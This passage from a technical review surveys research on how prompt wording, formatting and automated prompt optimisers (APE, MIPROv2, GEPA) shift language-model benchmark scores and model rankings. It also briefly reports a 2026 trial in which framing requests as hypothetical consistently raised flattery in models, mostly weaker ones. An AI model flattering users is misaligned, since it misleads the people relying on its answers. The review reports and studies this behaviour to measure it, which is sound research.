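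Two other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the judge chose the better of two replies to each of ten questions. Two equivalent judging prompts produced the same majority choice on eight questions with GPT-4o mini and on seven with GPT-4.1 mini. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the work of AI agents, found that changing the judging prompt's format shifted scores by more than five points for one pairing of judge and model, while repeated runs differed by at most 0.6 points. The effect did not carry over consistently to a second pairing.

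These results do not refute Hua and colleagues, because their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether two short answers matched, which is easier than rating a summary. A judge without a reference answer is more likely to reintroduce prompt sensitivity into the scores.

### Formatting in later models, and what reduces its effect

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) repeated the formatting experiment on later models and compared ways to reduce the effect of formatting. They used FormatSpread's scheme to build ten formats per task, and tested eight open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks.

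For all eight models, scores varied more across formats with exact matching of written replies than with probability ranking. The standard deviation was about 16 points with written replies and 1.5 with ranking for Gemma 2 9B, and 5.5 and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore recommend probability ranking, the method that Hua and colleagues blame. The two papers probably disagree because their prompts differ. Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples in each prompt, in the same format as the question, so the natural continuation is a bare answer. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues contain no examples, and several ask for a full phrase.

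Formatting changes affected larger models less. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues did not rescore any of these answers with a judge, so the true effect may be smaller. Newer models have since replaced these, and Brittlebench tests more recent ones.

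Batch Calibration worked best for the small models. It averages the log-probability the model gives each possible answer over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's score on each question. If a format makes the model favour one label on every question, the subtraction removes the bias. The method significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight. This fits the stereotype task, where the format seemed to push the model towards a wrong label. But the method assumes that the answers are roughly balanced. When Seleznyov and colleagues built test sets in which one answer was correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than that of any other method.

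Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could drag down the average. For DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, taking a majority vote instead reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases. The average spread fell from 4.5 points to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1. Voting therefore protects against an unlucky choice of format, but it required several runs per question and raised accuracy by only 0.1 points for each model compared with a typical format.

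Fine-tuning the small models on examples in many formats raised their accuracy considerably but significantly reduced the spread for only one of the eight. Sadrieh suggests this may be because, when a model trains on several phrasings of the same question at once, the phrasings often push a parameter in opposite directions. Averaging the updates then shrinks them by about a fifth. Merging the updates by keeping only the majority direction for each parameter nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy, in models whose weights were all trainable.

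## Brittlebench (2026): how far recent models move when the wording changes

Most models in the formatting experiments were small or came out before 2025. Romanou and colleagues at Meta tested two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Their evaluation suite, Brittlebench, alters the prompts in existing tests without changing the correct answers and measures how far accuracy falls. The October 2026 version reports more than 1,800 runs on eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA). The other two are HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

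### What changed in the prompts

Brittlebench changes prompts in four ways. It adds word-level noise, such as typos, missing function words like "of", runs of extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. It pads the text with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after. It adds context in the form of a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording. It also uses paraphrases by GPT-4o, which rewrote each question with different vocabulary, with a different sentence structure, or freely. The typo program gives every word a 50% chance of an error, which is more than careless typing would normally produce.

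Romanou and colleagues counted a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered with the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted function words, split words and merged words), and five failed this test. The failures came from damage to key phrases, such as a split "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. The experts also rated the paraphrases, giving them 4 or 5 out of 5 about 98% of the time. The altered questions therefore nearly always had the same answer, though they may have differed in difficulty for a reader.

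### How much accuracy fell

The table shows accuracy with the original prompt and the drop in percentage points for each family of changes, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests, run without worked examples. Each drop is for the most harmful change in its family, so it is the worst of three results, or of six for word-level noise.

| Model | Original prompt (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
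|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

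Unlike a typo, which damages the text, a paraphrase replaces it with other well-formed text. Of the four kinds of change, paraphrase is the closest to what people usually mean by "wording", and it did the least harm. For every model except GPT-5, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. For the two Llama 3.1 models, all three kinds of paraphrase raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewrites may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language.

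*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed 7% to 22% of the answers from GPT-4.1 and three older or smaller OpenAI models on two factual benchmarks, and lowered their accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

GPT-5's losses are harder to interpret. It lost at least 3.5 points from every change except padding. Even extra spaces around punctuation had this effect, though they lowered no other model's score by more than about one point. Losses this uniform may come from something other than the edits, such as an unusually good run with the original prompts. The 95% interval for its 5.7-point paraphrase drop runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Minimal reasoning also put GPT-5 below Qwen 3 32B on the original questions, so these results are weak evidence of how it performs at its usual settings.

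Claude's 6.5-point drop came from runs of extra spaces, while typos lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points. Padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised its accuracy. The effect of typos varies a lot between studies, partly because they use different numbers and kinds of typos. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tested six models on French text, the heavier keyboard-typo setting lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

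The quotation marks caused Llama 3.1 8B's 21.6-point loss, probably in part because of how the answers were scored. The models had to put their answer letter inside a tag, and a program read only that tag. When the prompts also contained worked examples, quotation marks cut this model's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing on four options would score 25%, so many replies probably contained no answer that the program could read. Hua and colleagues blamed this kind of scoring error for much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

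On HumanEval, word-level noise cut Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damaged words into its programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which can't run. But on GSM8K, added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 53.8% to 65.6%. A benchmark's original prompt is not always the best one, so a drop measured from it can understate the gap between the best and worst wordings.

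### Changes in model rankings

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each test before and after each change. In 63% of cases, a single change altered the order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how much the order changed. With six models, swapping two adjacent models lowers it to 0.94.

Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases, which corresponds to about two or three such swaps. It was 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Rankings changed less when prompts included worked examples.

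Some of these swaps would probably happen even if the prompts stayed the same. The two Llama 70B models, for example, are less than two points apart on average, and on a test with a few hundred questions, a handful of changed answers could reverse their order. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not measure how often that happens.

### Splitting the variance

To measure how often the model's result on a question changes, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the question-by-prompt table into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to prompt sensitivity.

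Let $a_q$ be the share of prompts under which the model answers question $q$ correctly, and let $\bar a$ be the average of all the cells. A set of zeros and ones with mean $m$ has variance $m(1-m)$, so the whole table has variance $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ and the row for question $q$ has variance $a_q(1-a_q)$. The total then splits exactly:

$$\bar a(1-\bar a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q (a_q-\bar a)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_q a_q(1-a_q)$$

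This follows from expanding the right-hand side. The difficulty term is the average of $a_q^2$ minus $\bar a^2$, and the prompt term is $\bar a$ minus the average of $a_q^2$. The averages of $a_q^2$ cancel, leaving $\bar a-\bar a^2$.

The difficulty term is large when the model nearly always solves some questions and nearly always fails others. The prompt term is above zero only when the result on some question changes with the prompt. The brittleness score is the prompt term divided by the total.

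In the ten-question example, prompts A, B and C all solve the same two questions, all fail one, and have mixed results on the other seven. 60% of the cells are correct, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each mixed question has a row variance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, and the other three have none, so the prompt term is 7 × 0.222 / 10 = 0.156. The brittleness score is 0.156 / 0.24, or 65%.

Like a large oracle gap, a high score can occur even when every prompt is equally accurate.

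Romanou and colleagues found that prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four multiple-choice tests. Harsher prompt changes would account for a larger share, so these shares are only comparable between models tested with the same changes.

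The prompt share is also an upper bound, because each cell holds the result of a single run. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a question under every prompt. Wording makes no difference, but if the model answers once under each of three prompts, its results will be mixed three times out of four, and the formula attributes that variance to the prompts. If $\pi_{qp}$ is the probability that the model solves question $q$ under prompt $p$, the full split has three terms:

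$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\pi_{qp}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\pi_{qp})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q,p}\big[\pi_{qp}(1-\pi_{qp})\big]$$

The terms stand for difficulty, wording and chance. Romanou and colleagues turned random sampling down where they could, so they assume the chance term is close to zero. Any remaining chance variation is mostly counted in the prompt share, and only repeated runs of the same prompt can separate the two.

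Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes a separate term for repeated runs and finds that prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, where four prompts scored between 83.9% and 85.3%. Romanou and colleagues found a share of over half on MMLU, but the two results are compatible. Messing split the variance of the average score, in which gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancel, and used prompts that kept the task and answer format fixed, with no typos or padding.

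### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning step by step reduced the accuracy that Claude Opus 4.5 lost to typos, deleted function words and extra spaces by only about a seventh. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, these changes lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% when the model answered directly, a drop of 2.79 points, and from 93.02% to 90.64% when it reasoned first, a drop of 2.38 points. The changes also slightly lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

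These drops are smaller than those in the table, where the same three changes lowered Claude's score by 4.3 to 6.5 points. This analysis left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer, so the smaller drops are further evidence that unreadable replies inflate some of the drops in the table. The analysis also probably counts every question equally, which would give MMLU the most weight because it has so many questions.

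In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a keyboard typo in 10% of the words in four benchmarks and found that accuracy fell more with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with reasoning set to high, though its accuracy on clean text was almost the same in both settings. Most of the failures on GSM8K came from damaged numbers. If the typo program altered digits, some of those questions no longer had the same answer. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by keeping typos out of equations.

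### Why the same meaning gives a different answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A language model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each layer of the network updates it. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $y$ be the correct next word. If the two states are close, a first-order (straight-line) approximation combined with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

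$$\big|\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0)\big| \lesssim \big\|\nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0)\big\| \cdot \big\|h_1 - h_0\big\|$$

The first factor on the right is how steeply the answer's log-probability changes as the state moves, and the second is the distance between the two states. Liu and Chu found that this distance grows through the layers of language models when the two prompts have the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. If a model instead pulled such prompts together, the distance would shrink towards zero and wording could hardly matter. An image classifier does something like this, since its middle layers bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

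In Qwen 1.5 4B, typos pushed the states furthest apart, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. This order roughly matches the Brittlebench results. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. However, a high upper bound only means that a large difference is possible, and the approximation may be poor for states as far apart as 70. They tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier.

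Zhu and colleagues have a more specific explanation for why typos lower accuracy. Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and a typo such as "expkains" breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces. These pieces receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. Filler words such as "um" lengthen the prompt without breaking any words, and barely lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with keyboard typos and 56.9% with swapped letters.

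Brittlebench also tried to recover the accuracy lost to rewording by restoring parts of Llama 3.1 8B's original internal state. Restoring the original words' representations recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the original attention pattern alone lowered accuracy further. Restoring both recovered 71%. Each condition used 100 questions, so the margins of error are wide, and restoring both did not help one of the other three models.

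Wording may also matter more when instructions are vague. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) sent 12,000 instructions to one Qwen model in 11 versions each, and a second model scored the replies. Instructions with higher average scores varied less between versions. Adding technical terms and explicit directions cut the variation by 40.7% on coding tasks. This study is weaker evidence, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, and some versions deliberately made the request vaguer.

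### Tests on newer models

Rewording an instruction can matter far more than paraphrasing a multiple-choice question. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of an exact length. They used 100 short tasks, collected three answers for each wording, and had a program count the words. Across eleven of the models, answers had the right length 49.5% of the time when the prompt said "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time when it said "Avoid using any number of words other than N". A second run of the first wording gave 49.2%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

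Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain it either. In a check, nine models scored 54.9% with the plain wording and 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped order compared with the plain wording, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. The effect may be larger than in Brittlebench because this single sentence is all the test measures.

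Two other studies from 2026 found large effects in individual models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 classified 53.9% of 154 contract clauses correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and 92.9% without them. With the examples, it answered "yes" to nearly every clause. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy as a judge from 99.6% to 82.3%. The same change shifted the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by two points or less.

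There is little evidence on how wording affects alignment tests, which measure traits such as honesty and flattery instead of accuracy. A small trial in July 2026 reworded a few test prompts in 26 ways for 14 models, up to Claude Opus 4.8. Rewording often changed scores more than repeating the same prompt did, most clearly on flattery, but the direction of the change was not consistent across models or tests. However, framing a request as hypothetical consistently raised flattery, mostly in weaker models.

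*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related easy questions. They included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the newest models in these experiments. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Each model tried every question four times, and these five got all 16 attempts right for only 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, that figure would be about 61%, so the failures cluster in certain groups.

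Wording may cause part of this inconsistency, but the test can't measure how much. The questions in a group differ in names, clause order or images, and sometimes in the correct answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

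## Prompt optimisers: how the best task-level prompt is found and scored

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote or altered a set of prompts and compared them. A prompt optimiser automates this work, usually by having a language model write the candidates. It still produces one prompt for the whole task, and that prompt is the baseline any per-question method has to beat.

### The objective and the measuring routine

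Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, wrote the goal as a formula that later work has kept. For a task with questions $q$ and correct answers $a$, find the prompt

$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\big[f(p,q,a)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the score for one answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the expectation is over every question the task could produce. Nobody can calculate $p^\star$ exactly, because there are endless possible prompts and often only a few hundred example questions. An optimiser therefore tests a limited number of prompts and estimates each one's expected score from its average score on example questions. The formula does not distinguish a prompt that helps the model reason from one that merely suits the scoring program.

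A sound measurement uses three sets of questions. The optimiser learns from the text and answers of the training questions. It then picks the candidate prompt that scores highest on the selection questions (also called validation questions), without using the text of those questions. The researchers score both this prompt and the starting prompt on the held-out questions and report the difference. A second search may end with a different prompt, so they should repeat the whole process several times.

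To judge how well an optimised prompt generalises, we need the starting prompt's score on both the training and held-out questions, because one set may be easier than the other. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, optimised prompts for Llama 3 8B on ScoNe, a test of reasoning about nested negation. The starting prompt scored 57.0% on the training questions and 69.1% on the held-out ones. The final prompts averaged 74.6% and 79.4% over five runs. Although the final score was higher on the held-out questions, the gain was smaller, at 10.3 points compared with 17.6 on the training questions.

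### APE: propose, score and filter

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an optimiser by Zhou and colleagues, shows a language model a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and asks which instruction would produce those outputs. By default, it collects 50 candidate instructions this way. It then scores every candidate on a small random batch of training questions, drops the weak ones, tests the rest on new batches, and scores the few that remain on the whole training set.

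In an optional last step, the model generates variants of the best candidates and the process repeats. This raised the average quality of the pool, but the top instruction usually stayed the same.

APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks tested. Its best-known result came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Kojima and colleagues had found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT from 10.4% to 40.7%. Zhou and colleagues collected the reasoning the model produced with that phrase, discarded the cases with wrong answers, and searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the correct reasoning most probable. The winning phrase, which began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and went on to ask for certainty about the answer, scored 43.0%.

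A phrase written by people gained 30 points, and the automatic search added another 2.3 points, or about 30 more correct answers on the 1,319 test questions.

### MIPROv2 and GEPA

MIPROv2 is the later version of MIPRO, the optimiser that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built. It chooses worked examples as well as instructions, in three stages:

1. It runs the model on training questions and keeps the attempts that ended in a correct answer, to use as worked examples.
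2. A second model writes candidate instructions after receiving a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of those examples.
3. A statistical search tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, predicts which combinations will score well, and concentrates on those. From time to time, it scores the leading combination on the full training set, and it returns the best one it has fully scored.

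In the 2024 experiments with Llama 3 8B, most of the gain came from the examples. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two Wikipedia articles, the starting prompt scored 36.1%. The best method that changed only instructions reached 39.3%, a random search over examples reached 45.8%, and MIPRO, which changed both, reached 46.4%. Instructions mattered more when the task had rules that a few examples could not convey, such as a different answer format for people, dates and places.

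Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *GEPA* that improving the instructions alone could do better than this. GEPA runs a prompt on a few training questions. A language model then reads the full attempts, with comments on what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on those questions, GEPA scores it on the selection questions and adds it to a pool.

GEPA differs most from other optimisers in how it chooses which prompt to revise next. It records the highest score on each question, keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one question, and discards those that another candidate dominates. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random, favouring those with top scores on many questions. In the ten-question example, prompt C has the lowest accuracy but would stay in the pool because only C solves question 9.

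The hindsight oracle uses the same row-by-row information, but here it only guides the search for a single prompt. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 from always revising the highest-scoring prompt.

The table shows held-out scores for two models. HoVer tests whether a program can find the documents needed to check a claim. PUPA covers requests containing private information, and IFBench tests whether replies obey precise constraints. The last two are maths tests.

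| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, start | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
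| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average with Qwen3 8B and 12.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini. TextGrad, an optimiser that revises a prompt using a model's written criticism of the prompt's failures, gained 6.1 with GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA also gained 5.9 points more on average than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights of Qwen3 8B instead of its prompt, though GRPO did better on AIME.

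HotpotQA accounts for a large part of these averages. Without it, GEPA's average gain with GPT-4.1 Mini falls to 8.4 points. The programs for several of these tasks call the model more than once, with a prompt for each call, so the gains may not carry over to a single instruction placed before a question. The AIME 2025 maths contest has only 30 problems. Its scores are consistent with five answers to each, which would make the 10-point gain 15 more correct answers out of 150.

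On three of the six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a full MIPROv2 search returned a prompt that scored lower than the one it started with.

More recent tests suggest that the model writing the prompts can matter as much as the search. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) used GEPA and TextGrad to optimise prompts for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the revisions. On PlanBench, a test of planning how to stack blocks, the starting prompt scored about 5%, GEPA's prompt 50.8% and TextGrad's 51.5%. Prompts that Claude Opus 5 wrote after reading only ten attempts, without any search, averaged 58.1%.

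### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, compared six optimisers on eight models. They ran 141 searches, three for each usable pairing of model and optimiser, at a total cost of about $800. They trained on 559 chess puzzles and held out another 559. The model receives the position and a list of legal moves, and solves a puzzle only if all its moves, from one to five, match the reference solution. Every search began with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new instructions.

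The table shows how many models had an average score over three runs that rose or fell. The last column shows how many of the gains passed a one-sided significance test. The remaining models' scores did not change, mostly because the search found no prompt that beat the original in training. SIMBA could not run on one of the eight models.

| Optimiser | Changes | Models up | Models down | Largest gain | Largest loss | Significant gains |
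|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Instructions and examples | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3 |
| SIMBA | Instructions and examples | 5 | 1 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| BootstrapRandomSearch | Examples | 4 | 3 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 3 |
| COPRO | Instructions | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| BootstrapFewShot | Examples | 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 2 |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | 2 | 5 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Most of the large gains came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The largest loss came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose accuracy fell from 31.7% to 23.2% when BootstrapFewShot added worked examples. No optimiser raised Luna's average. Of the 43 pairings in which at least one search changed the prompt, 14 showed statistically significant gains. About two would be expected by chance, so most of the 14 are probably real, but some are tiny. One amounts to two or three more puzzles solved out of 559.

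Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* that gains shrink as models grow. On a sentiment test, one optimiser raised accuracy by 12% in relative terms for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but by only 1.1%, or three more correct answers out of 500, for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3. The chess results show no such simple pattern. GPT-4o Mini, the weakest of the eight models, barely changed, while Flash Lite, the third strongest, gained most.

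Prompts also transferred unevenly between models. When Lesort and colleagues gave each model the prompts they had optimised for the others, accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases and fell in 16. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on the model it was optimised for, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. Transfer worked better in Agrawal and colleagues' test of two models, where prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B gained 9.0 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

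### What optimisation does to model rankings

In the chess study, Flash Lite scored 26.3% before prompt optimisation, behind Luna at 31.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 31.9%. With each model's best optimiser, Flash Lite led with 33.9%, Muse Spark reached 32.7%, and Luna stayed at 31.7%. Lesort and colleagues chose each model's best optimiser by its held-out score, which favours models whose scores vary a lot. Flash Lite's lead over Muse Spark is about one standard deviation between runs, so only its lead over Luna looks secure.

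*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at SAP and Stanford, found larger changes in model rankings. The researchers optimised instructions separately for five unnamed models from 2024 on three public and five internal SAP datasets. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau averaged 0.23, so on average about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order and four swapped. When the search could also choose worked examples, tau averaged 0.36 over the three public datasets.

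This supports optimising for each model before choosing one for an application, but the tau values make the case look stronger than it is. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, tau was −0.11, but after optimisation all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% on 500 questions, so a few answers could decide the order. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once. Their text-to-SQL task had just 56 examples, and they tested on all of them, including the ones the optimiser had learned from.

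Some of the gains also came from the scoring program. On GSM8K, Model D went from joint third, with 81.3%, to first, with 93.0%. The program took the last whole number in a reply as the answer. In one example, the model correctly concluded that Tom had 91 trees left "after 10 years", but the program recorded 10. The optimised prompt asked the model to put its final answer prominently at the end.

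### Higher accuracy and a broken output format

An optimiser can also raise the measured score while breaking requirements that nobody scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on Claude Haiku 4.5, and fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt told the model to reply with only a single JSON object (structured text that programs can read). It also required valid citations, an answer of at most 20 words, and the reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the text did not contain the answer. The optimisers received only the exact-match score, the share of answers identical to the reference.

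GEPA raised exact match from 19.3% to 53.6%, TextGrad raised it to 51.7% and MIPROv2 to 40.6%. Violations of the citation requirement also rose, by a net 11 to 42 points.

The cause was the length limit. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, but each reply had to fit into 200 tokens. Between 13.9% and 47.0% of the replies ended before any readable answer appeared, and Han and Kim counted each of these as breaking every requirement. They re-ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

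| HotpotQA | Start | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the higher limit, the model met the citation, length and abstention requirements at least about as often as before, and MIPROv2 went from the worst of the three optimisers to the best. A comparison of optimisers can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to them. However, under the optimised prompts, 26% to 62% of replies still opened with reasoning, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt, even though the instruction to output only JSON was usually still in the prompt. A program that expects only JSON would reject every reply that opened with reasoning.

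Much of the gain probably came from replacing a starting prompt that demanded only JSON, which discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning on questions that take several steps. Han and Kim did not test a starting prompt that asked for reasoning, and such a prompt, written by hand, may have achieved part of the 21 to 34 point gain. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the starting prompt already scored 90.8% and none of the optimisers made much difference.

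Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for a prompt that lowers accuracy without changing the task. It added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary maths prompt, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed replies ended with a literal copy of the placeholder for the final answer instead of a number, so this too was mainly a failure of format.

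### Why optimising on fewer questions can give a better prompt

Training a prompt search on more questions can produce worse prompts, even though more questions give a better estimate of each prompt's expected score. *p1* reports a case in which one copy of Qwen3 4B learned to write system prompts by reinforcement learning, rewarded for the accuracy of a second, unchanging copy that used them. Its prompts scored 47.0% on AIME 2025 before training, 47.2% after training on all 30 problems of AIME 2024, and 54.0% after training on just two of the 30.

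*p1* explains this by splitting the differences between candidates' measured scores into real differences and chance. Let $\pi_{qp}$ again be the probability that the model solves question $q$ with prompt $p$, and suppose that the optimiser scores each prompt on $K$ questions with $M$ answers per question. Averaged over all ways of picking the $K$ questions from the training set, the two parts are approximately

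$$\text{real} = \frac{V}{K} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)C, \qquad \text{chance} = \frac{W}{KM}$$

$V$ is how much a question's success probability varies between prompts, averaged over questions. $C$ is the average covariance between two questions: it is positive if prompts that help one question tend to help the other, zero if their preferences are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. $W$ is the average of $\pi_{qp}(1-\pi_{qp})$, the randomness of a single answer. Dividing the first part by the second gives the strength of the signal:

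$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{chance}} = \frac{M\,\big(V + (K-1)\,C\big)}{W}$$

Computing time limits the total number of answers, $KM$. *p1* tested each prompt with either one answer to each of 30 questions or 16 answers to each of two. If a prompt's performance on one question is unrelated to its performance on another, $C$ is zero and the signal is 16 times stronger with two questions than with 30. If the differences between prompts are the same on every question, $C$ equals $V$ and the signals are almost equal, at $30V/W$ with 30 questions and $32V/W$ with two.

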